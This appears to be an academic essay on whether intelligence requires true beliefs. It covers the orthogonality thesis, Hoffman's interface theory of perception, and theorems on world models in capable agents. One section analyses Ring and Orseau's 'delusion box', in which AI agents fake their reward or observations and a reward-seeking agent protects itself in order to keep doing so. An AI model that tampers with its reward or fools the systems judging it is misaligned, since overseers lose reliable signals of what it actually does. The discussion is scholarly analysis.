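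Danaher expects committed moral realists, who think there are moral facts to discover, to reject the idea of overriding desires and say that moral beliefs are the strongest motives of all. He also finds it hard to imagine an AI with nothing like beliefs or desires. The reply that intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs seems the best of the three, because the objection depends on the agent having moral beliefs in particular, not just more true beliefs. A machine could know a lot about steel wire without having any moral beliefs. To predict how people would react to its plans, it would need to know what they think is wrong, but not whether they are right. If moral facts never affect what happens, an agent could predict everything relevant to making paperclips without believing any of them. The objection would be stronger if moral facts did affect what happens, because an agent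 might then need to know them to predict well.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis for a different reason. It counts knowledge as part of intelligence and argues that what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs, so we can't separate intelligence from values. But if agents learn what they need, an agent that needs only paperclips would mostly learn how to make them. This suggests that it could be very good at making paperclips without learning any moral truths.

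### Is a planner like natural selection?

When Danaher introduces Bostrom's definition of intelligence, he presumes that skill at getting what you want includes an ability to acquire true or reasonably true beliefs, because you need them to manipulate the world reliably. But when he discusses Bostrom's replies, he suggests that an agent might get what it wants without such beliefs. He compares this to Plantinga's argument that evolution could produce creatures that survive with false beliefs. He considers natural selection a perfect example of a means-end process, with the survival of genes as its end.

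The analogy is weak because natural selection doesn't work out in advance what will succeed. You could open a safe in a similar way, by trying one combination after another without any belief about which is right. If there are 10,000 combinations, you will need about 5,000 attempts on average. But if an alarm goes off after the third wrong attempt, your chance of success is only 3 in 10,000. A thief who wants to do better has to know the combination, or something useful, such as where the owner wrote it down. A planner is in the same position whenever failed attempts have serious consequences, and much of the value of planning is that it avoids those attempts.

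Natural selection also has no beliefs of its own. Plantinga's argument is about the beliefs of the creatures that selection produces. A planner, however, uses its own beliefs to choose what to do, so if it is wrong about the results of its actions, it will choose badly unless its errors happen to cancel out.

Natural selection is more like developing a machine, if the developers try many versions and keep the ones that get good results. They could end up with a machine whose false beliefs made no difference in their tests. Danaher is more optimistic, since people would guide the early development of AI and presumably ensure that machines tended to acquire true beliefs. But he notes that Bostrom claims only that high intelligence may not bring true beliefs in the domains we might like, which is harder to refute. This claim is enough to answer the motivating belief objection, and it doesn't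 depend on Plantinga.

### Agents that can fake what they observe

A thief who opens the safe has changed something in the world, but in Legg and Hutter's formula, success is the reward the agent receives, which may not match what has happened. *General purpose intelligence* relies on reward to defend the orthogonality thesis. If we can measure progress towards a goal, we can reward AIXI for it, and AIXI will pursue that goal at least about as well as any other agent could. But strictly speaking, AIXI would be pursuing the reward.

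In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to change it. Suppose an agent is supposed to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees, and gets a reward whenever the thermometer reads 20. It could heat the greenhouse, or it could use the box to fake the reward. Ring and Orseau considered four agents based on AIXI:

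- A reward-seeking agent programs the box to give it the maximum reward. If it would get a fraction r of the maximum without the box, it starts to use the box, at the latest, when its credence that there is one exceeds 1/(2 − r). For r = 0.5, this is two thirds.
- A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is to make certain observations, programs the box to show them.
- A prediction-seeking agent, which tries to predict its next observation, programs the box to show something easy to predict.
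- A knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, doesn't keep using the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has made up.

The reward-seeking agent doesn't need any false beliefs. It fakes only the reward, so it can still see that the plants are freezing, and it has to understand the box to use it. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their other observations, so they can no longer observe the world. The prediction-seeking agent could predict its next observation correctly every time while learning nothing about the greenhouse, which is a problem for the view that skill at prediction guarantees knowledge of the world.

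These agents all fail if their goal is to keep the greenhouse warm, but they succeed if it is to receive a high reward or see a certain reading. Legg and Hutter had noticed this problem. They wrote that their framework would become meaningless if the agent had complete control over its reward, and suggested using a separate system to judge the state of the environment and reward the agent accordingly. This would work only if the agent couldn't fake the information that the separate system uses.

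Even an agent that fakes its observations may need some true beliefs to protect itself. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can alter the agent's program. A reward-seeking agent would behave much like one that cares only about survival, because it has to stay intact to keep using the box. It would benefit from knowing about anything that threatened it. The prediction-seeking agent faces a dilemma, because faking its observations shuts out the information it needs about threats. The goal-seeking agent might find somewhere safe before turning to the box.

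### Several kinds of intelligence

Critics of *Superintelligence* complain that Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean several things: the ability to do the mental work that people do, a single quantity of general ability, and skill at prediction and planning. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a similar charge against the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. They think the claim that people would lose control of a superintelligent machine is about general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at choosing means. If so, the argument can't combine the two claims. Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence.

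This dispute affects which true beliefs intelligence requires. General intelligence covers the mental work people do, including answering questions about history and, if there are moral facts, working out what they are. An agent can't do this work well without getting the answers right, so general intelligence requires true beliefs about these subjects by definition. Instrumental intelligence requires true beliefs only where they help the agent reach its goals. If Häggström is right, a machine could be intelligent enough to take control while being wrong or ignorant about much that people understand.

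Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to treating skill as intelligence. He argues that developers can make a system as skilled as they like by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, and that skill gained this way doesn't show whether the system could learn something else. He defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new situations are from that experience.

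On this definition, having more true beliefs at the start can make an agent count as less intelligent. Suppose two drivers arrive in a new town, one with a perfect map and the other with none. After a week, both deliver 95 per cent of their parcels on time. They are equally skilled, but the driver without a map is more intelligent by Chollet's measure because he learned more to reach that level. If both moved to another town, the map would be useless, but the driver who had learned the streets without one could learn the new ones the same way.

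Chollet also measures how far a task goes beyond an agent's experience. He takes the shortest program that performs perfectly in training and the shortest one that does well enough on the test. The difficulty is the share of the test program that you would still have to write if you already had the training program. If the test program is 1,000 bits long and you would still have to write 300 of those bits, the difficulty is 0.3.

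When this difficulty is high, it can help to remember things that have been useless so far. Suppose a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is labelled "false" and the point 0.15 is labelled "true". A very short rule that fits both is that points above zero are true and all others are false. The rule fails if the next point, −0.1, is labelled "true". A system that had stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. Chollet thinks this is why children learn so much that they have no immediate use for. But if −0.1 had been labelled "false", the short rule would have been right and copying the nearest label would have been wrong. Remembering more facts helps only if the system generalises from them in a way that suits the task.

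*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning is all we mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one way intelligence shows itself.

Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter that a single scale could cover every possible agent. Nobody can learn from data without making assumptions, and he thinks people are born with some useful ones, such as that objects don't suddenly vanish and that other creatures have goals. These assumptions help people learn quickly because they are roughly true of the world people live in, but they don't help with every task. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when researchers ask them for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest unvisited point.

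## Perception tuned to use or to truth: simulations and proofs from 2010 to 2026

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman doubts that even the assumptions Chollet considers innate are roughly true. On his interface theory of perception, our senses work like a computer desktop. A blue icon in the corner of the screen lets you open or delete a file, but the file itself isn't blue or in the corner. Hoffman thinks evolution likewise gave us perceptions that guide action without resembling what is there. If he is right, an animal could be very good at getting what it needs while its senses misrepresented nearly everything.

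### Animals that compete for territory

In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) explored the idea with simulated animals that compete in pairs. In the simplest game, three territories each hold between 1 and 100 units of food. One animal picks a territory, and the other picks from the remaining two. Types of animal that get more food become more common in the next generation.

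One type of animal sees exactly how much food each territory has. The other sees green if the amount is above a boundary and red if it isn't, and picks a green territory if it can. With the best boundary, about 58, the two-colour animal gets about 70 units on average when it picks first. It would get 75.5 with exact sight and 50.5 by picking at random. A single boundary provides most of the benefit of exact sight, and it takes 3 bits of information instead of about 20. Mark and colleagues subtract from both types' totals for the information they use, and let the two-colour animal pick first because it has less to look at. Under most of the settings they tried, the animal with exact sight dies out.

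So far this shows only that accuracy can be too expensive, as it was for some of the mice. The two-colour animal isn't wrong about anything, because a green territory always has more food than a red one. In a further game, Mark and colleagues made 50 units the best amount, with the payoff falling away on both sides, and compared three types. The first sees exact amounts. The second has three percepts (things it can see) that follow the order of the amounts, for little, medium and much. The third also has three percepts, but they follow the payoff, so it may see very small and very large amounts as the same colour. These are their average payoffs against an opponent of the third type:

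| What the animal sees | Information is free | Information costs the first type 10% of its payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Exact amounts | 64.5 | 58.0 |
| Three percepts in order of amount | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Three percepts in order of payoff | 61.8 | 61.4 |

The animal that sees the exact truth wins when gathering information uses up none of its payoff. It loses to the third type once this uses up more than about 4.3 per cent of its payoff, or about 0.5 per cent if each territory has 30 resources to look at. The second type dies out whenever it competes with the third, even though its payoff is less than 5 per cent lower. Mark and colleagues conclude only that selection can drive true perceptions to extinction.

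### Two percepts and a frog

We can work out a simpler case by hand. Suppose a frog must choose between two ponds to lay its eggs in. The amount of salt in a pond is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The payoff is 50 when the amount is 50, and drops by 1 for every unit above or below that. The frog has only two percepts.

If the agent sees "little" below 50 and "much" above, it orders the amounts correctly, but this doesn't help it choose. Ponds of both kinds have an average payoff of 25, so it might as well choose at random. Offered ponds at 48 and 90, it picks the worse one half the time.

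If it instead sees "near" between 25 and 75 and "far" otherwise, the near ponds are worth 37.5 on average and the far ones 12.5. At least one of two ponds is near three quarters of the time, so the frog gets

0.75 × 37.5 + 0.25 × 12.5 = 31.25.

A frog with perfect sight would get 33.3. The comparison is a little unfair to the first frog, because 50 is the worst place for its boundary. But even with the best boundary for an ordered pair of percepts, 25 or 75, it would get only 28.1.

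Hoffman and Singh (2012), in *Computational evolutionary perception*, give an example with four percepts and a resource whose payoff is highest at amounts of 25 and 75. An animal that divides the range of amounts into four equal parts gets the same average payoff from each part, so its percepts don't help it choose. An animal whose percepts follow the payoff chooses well but can't estimate the amount, because its best guess is 50 whatever it sees.

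### Is "near 50" a false percept?

The near-far frog knows little about salt, but it hasn't made a mistake. When it sees "near", the amount is between 25 and 75, and when it sees "far", the amount is outside that range. Its percepts are selective, like the belief "that's a fly or a pellet", which was always true but left something out. They would be false only if they also represented something else, for example that two ponds that look the same contain the same amount of salt.

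Hoffman and his colleagues call perceptions "veridical" if they preserve the structure of the world, such as the order from less to more. The near-far frog fails this test because "far" covers both ends of the scale. Critics object that you can't tell whether a percept is veridical until you know what it represents. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, a 2020 paper in defence of the interface theory, answers that an error-correcting code can detect that a message has changed in transit, whatever the message means.

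This answer doesn't fit the frog. A simple code of this kind adds a digit to each message so that the number of 1s is always even, and an odd number then shows that a digit has changed. The frog's percept is more like a thermometer marked only "freezing" and "not freezing", which leaves out most of the facts about temperature without getting any of them wrong.

Leaving out information can still do harm. Suppose the frog can swim upstream to fresher water or downstream to saltier water. If it perceives only "far", it knows to move but not which way, so it goes the wrong way half the time. Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2023) mention an objection of this kind in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*. Animals have to keep many quantities within limits, so they often need to know whether they have too much or too little, which they can learn from percepts that follow the order of the amounts.

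### What "fitness beats truth" proves

The interface theorists also have a mathematical proof. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, set up a contest between two strategies. Both animals have the same percepts, know how likely each state of the world is given each percept, and know the payoff of each state. They differ only in how they choose:

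- The "truth" strategy works out the single most probable state of the world behind each percept. It then picks the percept whose most probable state has the highest payoff.
- The "fitness-only" strategy works out the average payoff for each percept x, F(x) = Σ P(w | x) × f(w), where w is a state of the world and f(w) is its payoff. It then picks the percept with the highest average.

The fitness-only strategy always picks the percept with the highest average payoff, so it can't do worse on average than the truth strategy, and it does better whenever the two choose percepts with different average payoffs. The published version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021; online 2020), also measures how far the fitness-only strategy dominates and proves that this dominance grows with the number of possible percepts. This is presumably partly because more percepts give the truth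 strategy more pairs to rank wrongly.

Suppose a mouse can feed in one of two places. Staying alive is worth 100. Food in the first place adds 3, but there is a 5 per cent chance of a cat, which would leave the mouse with nothing. The second place adds only 1 but never has a cat. A mouse using the truth strategy judges that there is probably no cat in the first place, compares 103 with 101, and feeds there. A mouse using the fitness-only strategy compares 0.95 × 103, or about 98, with 101, and feeds in the second place.

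But the fitness-only mouse succeeds because it has an accurate credence that there is a cat, like the earlier mouse that ran without believing there was one. The theorem therefore shows that acting on your best guess as if it were certain is a mistake, not that accurate credences are a disadvantage. An animal with no credences might make the same choices if evolution had built the right preferences into it, but those preferences would still have to match the real probabilities and payoffs.

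The theorem also doesn't show which percepts will evolve, because it assumes both animals have the same ones. The evidence on that comes from the games, where percepts that followed the payoff did better than the same number of percepts that followed the amount.

### From useful categories to hidden reality

The games support the modest conclusion that an animal with few percepts should use them to mark differences that matter to it. Hoffman's conclusion goes much further. When he and Singh say that perception need not show us the truth, they mean that all its basic categories may be wrong, so that the world may contain no objects or surfaces at all. This goes beyond ordinary perceptual mistakes, such as a straight stick looking bent in water.

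The games don't show this, because all of them contain real territories, and an animal with payoff-tuned percepts wins by going to one that is actually good for it. If we treat the territories as stand-ins for whatever the world contains, the games show only that useful percepts can fail to preserve the world's structure, not that ours do.

*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* addresses this gap with a counting argument. Hardly any of the possible ways to assign payoffs to states of the world preserve the world's structure, and the share that do approaches zero as the number of states grows. For example, if we assign 11 different payoffs at random to 11 amounts of salt, the chance that the payoffs only rise or only fall as the amount of salt increases is 2 in 39,916,800.

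This resembles Plantinga's argument, in which he counted all the combinations of beliefs and desires we can imagine. Payoffs aren't random, since a pond with slightly more salt is usually about as good as one with slightly less. The paper's reply is that anyone who thinks some payoffs are likelier than others has to explain why natural selection would favour them, and that probably no one can. The similarity between neighbouring amounts seems a good enough explanation to reject a random assignment, but it doesn't make payoffs rise or fall steadily, as the frog's eggs show.

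Another objection is that the interface theory undermines itself. If we have no idea what the world is like, we can't find out that the theory is true, and we learned about natural selection by observing animals. The Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception* contains a reply to a critic who makes a similar argument. According to the reply, the theory rules out only simplistic links between perception and the world and leaves normal science intact. This makes the theory easier to defend, but much less surprising than the claim that there may be no objects.

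*Darwin's "Horrid" Doubt Revisited* (Esposito, 2025) concludes that we can neither fully accept evolutionary arguments against truth nor definitively reject them. Esposito thinks these arguments either defeat themselves or overlook some of the evidence, but that dismissing them requires assuming a necessary link between fitness and truth, which is very hard to establish in modern evolutionary biology. This leaves room for a link that holds only under certain conditions, which the next simulations tested for.

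### One pair of eyes, many goals

Hoffman points out that a piece of raw beef is valuable to a cheetah when it is hungry and wants to eat, but not when it is well fed and wants to mate. The cheetah has the same eyes in both cases, so percepts that suit one goal may not suit the other.

In 2012 Hoffman and Singh saw no principled reason to think that animals with more goals would have more veridical perceptions, but they left the question open until someone built detailed models. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues built such models in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022). Their example is a frog that lays its eggs in brackish water but finds the best food in fresh water.

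We can add this second goal to the earlier calculation. Suppose food is worth 50 in a pond with no salt, and its value falls steadily to 0 in a pond with 100. The frog chooses between two ponds as before, half the time for eggs and half the time for food, and always knows which it is after:

| The frog's two percepts | Eggs | Food | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near or far from 50 | 31.3 | 25.0 | 28.1 |
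| Below or above 50 | 25.0 | 31.3 | 28.1 |
| Below or above 33 | 27.8 | 30.6 | 29.2 |

The first two frogs are each very good at one task and no better than chance at the other. The third is fairly good at both. No other way of dividing the scale between two percepts does better than the third frog's, though a boundary at 67 does equally well. So the best system for the two goals together preserves the order of the world, although the best system for eggs alone doesn't.

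Berke and colleagues simulated this kind of competition on a larger scale. A resource comes in 11 amounts, and each of 1,000 animals sees every amount as either red or green. In each of 100 rounds, the animals choose among 2 to 11 of these amounts with some goal in mind. Each goal has its own payoff curve, which rises in some places and falls in others. An animal can prefer red for one goal and green for another, but it can't change which amounts look red. Animals with higher total payoffs leave more offspring, and each of the 11 amounts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching colour for an offspring.

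They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of goals. A system counted as veridical if the red amounts were all larger or all smaller than the green ones.

| Number of goals | Simulations in which the commonest system was veridical |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

Only about 1 per cent of the possible systems are veridical, so most systems in the first generation, and most of those produced by mutation, were not. Even so, with 2,000 goals, 82 per cent of the final animals divided the scale almost evenly, into one group of five amounts and one of six.

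The variety of goals matters more than the number. The first simulations needed many goals because Berke and colleagues picked them at random, which left many of them nearly the same. In a second set of simulations, they used just two goals and varied how much the payoff curves overlapped. When the curves were almost identical, about 10 per cent of simulations produced veridical systems. This rose to 91 per cent when the curves overlapped by half, and to 100 per cent when they overlapped by only a tenth.

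The result depends on several conditions, one of which is that perception doesn't change with the animal's goals. Many psychologists accept this, partly because illusions persist after you know about them, but others dispute it. If the frog could see "near" and "far" when it wanted to lay eggs, and "little" and "much" when it was hungry, it would get 31.3 for both. Similarly, an animal with more separate dimensions of perception than goals could devote one to each goal. Berke and colleagues suggest that the interface theory might be right about dung beetles, which have few goals, but not about people, who might look at a branch and want firewood, a weapon, a walking stick or a mast.

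The simulated animals also know the payoff curve for their current goal and correctly work out which colour is worth more. So they start with true means-end beliefs, and the simulations show which percepts are most useful to an animal that already has such beliefs.

### When the world changes

A change in the world can have the same effect as a second goal. Suppose the climate changes so that the frog's eggs also do best in fresh water. Near and far ponds are now equally good on average, so the near-far frog does no better than chance, however much it learns, but a frog that sees "little" and "much" can learn to prefer "little".

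Angelucci and colleagues argue that the earlier games favoured the interface strategy because they kept the environment fixed. They imagine sparrows that eat the larger worms, which causes a mutation for smaller worms to spread. A sparrow tuned to the old payoffs still looks for the same number of worms and goes hungry. One that can see how big the worms are moves to a place where they are larger or more plentiful.

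They also describe a model with two resources that rise and fall slightly out of step, and a payoff that depends partly on the gap between their cycles. One species is tuned exactly to the payoffs at the start, while the other roughly tracks both resources. The first does better at first, but the second eventually overtakes it.

Angelucci and colleagues call this model a sketch, and admit that an animal can track the resources without knowing what they are now worth. The second species therefore has an advantage only if it can also learn the new payoffs. The speed of change presumably matters too, because selection could retune the first species if the payoffs changed slowly enough.

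### The distinctions that goals require

Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, a 2026 preprint, looks for the exact conditions under which many goals lead to veridical perception. It assumes, as Berke and colleagues did, that the animal uses the same percepts for every goal. For any two states of the world, a and b, it defines

σ²(a, b) = the average over all goals of (payoff in a − payoff in b)²,

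where common or important goals count for more. If this is greater than zero, the goals separate the two states.

Suppose two ponds have 20 and 80 units of salt. Both are worth 20 for the frog's eggs, so if eggs are its only goal, σ² is zero and the frog doesn't need to tell the ponds apart. For food, they are worth 40 and 10. If the frog has both goals equally often, σ² is (0² + 30²)/2 = 450, so the frog does need to tell them apart.

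Dalla Riva measures an animal's loss as the average squared error of the best possible estimate of payoffs from its percepts. The main theorem is that this loss is zero if and only if the animal never has the same percept for two states whose payoffs differ for at least one of its goals. If the two ponds are the only ones and are equally likely, a frog that sees them as the same has a best estimate of 25 for the food in each. That estimate is off by 15 every time, so the frog's loss is (0² + 15²)/2 = 112.5.

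Dalla Riva calls percepts "ecologically veridical" if they make every distinction the goals require. Adding a goal can require new distinctions but never removes the need for existing ones. If no goal requires telling two states apart, they can look the same without any loss, which is why Hoffman's results hold for animals with a single goal. The theorem applies to any process that reduces the loss, and Richens and colleagues proved a related theorem about artificial agents with many goals. For natural selection, Dalla Riva proves that a large population moves towards the best percepts that mutations can reach from its starting point, which may not be the best possible ones.

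Zero loss also requires enough percepts. Berke and colleagues' simulated animals had only 2 percepts for 11 amounts, so they couldn't distinguish every amount from the others. For such cases, Dalla Riva proves only that the best system is the grouping with the smallest loss, not that this grouping keeps the order. The ordered split was best for the frog because of the shapes of its two payoff curves.

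The theorem also applies to tiny differences in payoff. If the pond at 80 were worth 20.1 for eggs instead of 20, that single goal would separate it from the pond at 20, but a frog that confused them would lose almost nothing. In Dalla Riva's simulations, each animal had 11 percepts for 11 states, enough to tell them all apart. About 63 per cent of the animals ended up telling all the states apart in the kind of environment where every pair differed substantially. The share was 17 per cent in another kind, and in the other four it was close to zero, because mutations blurred small differences faster than selection could restore them. The average loss was low in all six. An animal can therefore do very well at a wide range of goals and still fail to notice many differences that slightly affect its success.

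The theorem requires percepts to differ from one another but not to resemble anything. If we shuffled the 11 percepts, so that the frog's experience of the saltiest pond fell between its experiences of two fresh ones, its loss would stay the same. So the theorem doesn't refute Hoffman's claim that perception may have the wrong vocabulary. But a frog with shuffled percepts would have to learn the value of each one separately whenever it took up a new goal. A frog whose percepts kept the order of saltiness could try two ponds, find both good, and guess that a pond with saltiness between theirs would be good too.

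## What capable agents must know: theorems of 2024 to 2026

Dalla Riva's theorem is about which states of the world an animal has to tell apart. It leaves open how much the animal has to know about the effects of its actions. Since 2024, researchers in artificial intelligence have proved several theorems on that question. These theorems show what information an agent must contain to do as well as it does, however it came to act that way.

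### Coping with changes to the world

Suppose you look at a barometer each morning to decide whether to take an umbrella. A low reading usually comes before rain, so this works well. One day you hear that someone has jammed the needle at "low". If you know that air pressure causes both the reading and the rain, you ignore the barometer, but if you think the needle's position causes the rain, you still take an umbrella. On ordinary mornings, both beliefs would have served you equally well.

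Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a general version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. An agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it, meaning information about what influences what and with which probabilities. Each change resets some feature of the world, as jamming the needle does, either for certain or with some probability. If an agent has no regret (shortfall in average payoff) after any such change, its choices are enough to work out the causes and probabilities of everything that affects its payoff. This includes things like the barometer, which affects the payoff only through the agent's own decision.

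The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. As before, getting wet is a loss of 4 and carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1. To find the probability p that low pressure brings rain, we tell the agent, which can't see outside, that the pressure will be low with probability q and that the day will otherwise be dry. The chance of rain is then q × p, so the agent should take the umbrella when 4 × q × p is more than 1. We raise q slowly. If the agent first takes the umbrella at q = 0.5, then p = 1/(4 × 0.5) = 0.5. With more mixtures like this one, we can find the causes of low pressure, then their causes, and so on.

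An agent with a little regret may switch slightly too early or too late. If p is 0.5 and the agent's regret is at most 0.1, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.45 and 0.55, so we can place p only between about 0.45 and 0.56. If its regret is at most 0.05, we can place p between 0.48 and 0.53. Richens and Everitt prove in general that the error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. They also prove the converse, that a nearly correct causal model is enough for low regret.

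The theorem has exceptions. An agent that maximises its average payoff doesn't need to know about features of the world that affect only how much the payoff varies. The theorem also assumes that someone tells the agent what has changed. That seems a minor problem, because an agent that had to find out for itself would have a harder task and would presumably need to know at least as much.

A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision can't affect the parts of the world that matter to its payoff. Taking an umbrella meets this condition because it doesn't change the weather, but driving to the chemist doesn't, and neither does most of what we normally call pursuing a goal. A later paper, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), extends the theorem to decisions that change the world.

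### Many goals in a world that stays the same

Richens and colleagues keep the world fixed and vary the goals instead. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is a list of things to achieve in order, and its depth is the list's length. A goal can also offer alternatives, like the maintenance robot's choice between mending the machine and fetching an engineer. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

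The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet on how often something will happen. Suppose that a driver who sets off over a bridge gets across with probability P = 0.7 and otherwise has to turn back. We pick a number k and give the driver a choice:

- Sound the horn, then try the bridge ten times and get across at most k times.
- Flash the headlights, then try the bridge ten times and get across more than k times.

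Using the horn or the headlights commits the driver to a bet but has no effect on the bridge. The chance of getting across at most 6 times is 35 per cent, and the chance of at most 7 is 62 per cent. The best driver therefore flashes the headlights for every k up to 6 and sounds the horn from 7 onwards. We need to see only the first action for each k, and from the switch at 7 out of 10 we can infer that P is about 0.7.

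A less successful driver may switch in the wrong place, but not by much. A driver with a failure rate of 0.1 still has to switch at 7, while one with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

To get the general result, let N be the number of attempts, X the number of successes and k* the value of k at which the agent switches. The agent's choices on either side of the switch imply that

P(X ≤ k*) and P(X ≥ k*) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

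If δ is 0, both are at least one half, so k* is the median number of successes. If δ is larger, k* can be further from the average number of successes, NP. A standard inequality named after the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev limits how much probability can lie far from an average, and it implies that k* is within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of NP. We divide by N to get the error in P. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, getting to the bridge and getting the required result, and the first action adds one more, so n = 2N + 1. The final bound is

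|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, this gives:

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Attempts | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 5 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 50 | 0.075 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 50 | 0.015 |

In the last row, the possible error is larger than P itself, so an agent could be good at goals with a hundred steps and still treat a 1 in 100 event as impossible, or as more than twice as likely as it is. For the bound to guarantee an error of at most 0.001, the agent would have to be equally good at goals with about 22,000 steps. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited goals may need to know only about the more common events. If the rare event is the collapse of the bridge, being wrong about it could be very harmful.

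An agent with a high failure rate can still need to know P accurately if its goals are long enough. One that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals of depth 901 has to know P as accurately as one with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101. So even an agent that usually fails at very long tasks may need an accurate model, provided the best possible agent wouldn't do vastly better.

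### Agents with only immediate goals

The result is different for an agent whose goals all concern the next step. Suppose a driver only ever wants to cross a river in one move and can take either of two bridges. The driver needs to know which bridge is more likely to be open, but not how likely either is to be open. If both are open nine times in ten, or both one time in ten, either choice is optimal. Richens and colleagues prove that even the choices of an optimal agent of this kind put no limit on what any single probability could be.

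Such an agent doesn't need a world model in their sense. It still needs to get comparisons right, since a driver who always took the worse bridge wouldn't be optimal. This fits the success of Brooks's robots, whose tasks depended mostly on what their sensors could detect at the time.

### Recovering a model from simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of their method on simulated agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave the agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents at each of eleven amounts, and then estimated the world's probabilities from the agents' choices. These were the average errors:

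| Experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.066 | 0.031 |

Longer goals revealed more about the agents with a lot of experience, but little more about those that hadn't learned much. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions, but the method still worked reasonably well.

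These agents had world models built in and used them to plan. The experiment therefore shows that we can recover a model from an agent's choices. It doesn't test whether agents without a built-in model acquire one as they become more capable.

Richens and colleagues also compare their theorem with the one from 2024. Coping with changes to the world requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same world. An agent can be good at every goal in a fixed world if it can predict the next state from the current state and its action. It might predict that the pressure and the barometer reading will both be low tomorrow without a view on which causes the other. It needs to know the causal direction only if somebody might jam the barometer's needle.

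### Agents that choose at random

The proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random. A driver who tosses a coin to decide between the horn and the headlights wins half the time on average, whatever k and P are. No driver can have a win rate above 1, so this driver's failure rate is at most 0.5, even if the driver knows nothing about the bridge.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, therefore assumes a failure rate below one half, and proves that agents which sometimes choose at random still reveal P. The error after N attempts is at most

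√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

With 50 attempts, a failure rate of 0.1 and P = 0.5, this is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that doesn't randomise. As the failure rate approaches one half, L grows without limit and the bound becomes uninformative.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough if the agent doesn't randomise. Suppose P is 0.1, and the driver can bet on getting across at the first attempt or on having to turn back s times in a row. The chance of turning back 21 times in a row is 0.9²¹, or 10.9 per cent, and the chance of turning back 22 times in a row is 9.8 per cent. So the best driver bets on turning back if s is 21 and on getting across if s is 22. From these two choices we can work out that P is between 0.099 and 0.103.

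Nayebi also allows random choices, and requires the agent to do well only on average across the goals. This is more realistic, but it lets the agent be ignorant of part of its world. If a driver knows nine tenths of the roads perfectly and fails every goal that involves the rest, the average failure rate is 0.1. Making the goals longer would tell us nothing about the roads the driver doesn't know. So Nayebi's bound includes an error from the average failure rate that doesn't shrink as the goals get longer.

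### Agents that can't see everything

Cifuentes proves that the result holds even if the agent can't observe which state it is in. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. A blindfolded driver who drives around at random will eventually try the bridge ten times. The driver only has to choose the right bet at the start, and knowing P is enough for that. The driver may never find out that the goal has been achieved.

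This result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states of the world. If the goals are about what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, all policies do equally well and the agent doesn't need to know anything. This is the same difference as between an agent that wants the greenhouse to be warm and one that wants the thermometer to read 20. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

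Nayebi considers goals in which the agent bets on what it will see if it takes certain actions. An agent that does well at these bets must usually pick the more likely side, at least when the odds aren't close to even. It can do this without knowing the odds. Someone who always bets that the bridge will be open does equally well whether they think the chance is 60 per cent or 90 per cent.

We can estimate the agent's probability by asking it to choose between a bet on the bridge and a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning, and then varying that chance. If an agent chooses perfectly with ten tickets whose winning chances are spaced evenly from 5 to 95 per cent, our estimate will typically be within 0.05 of the true probability. With a single 50 per cent ticket, we learn only whether the probability is above or below one half.

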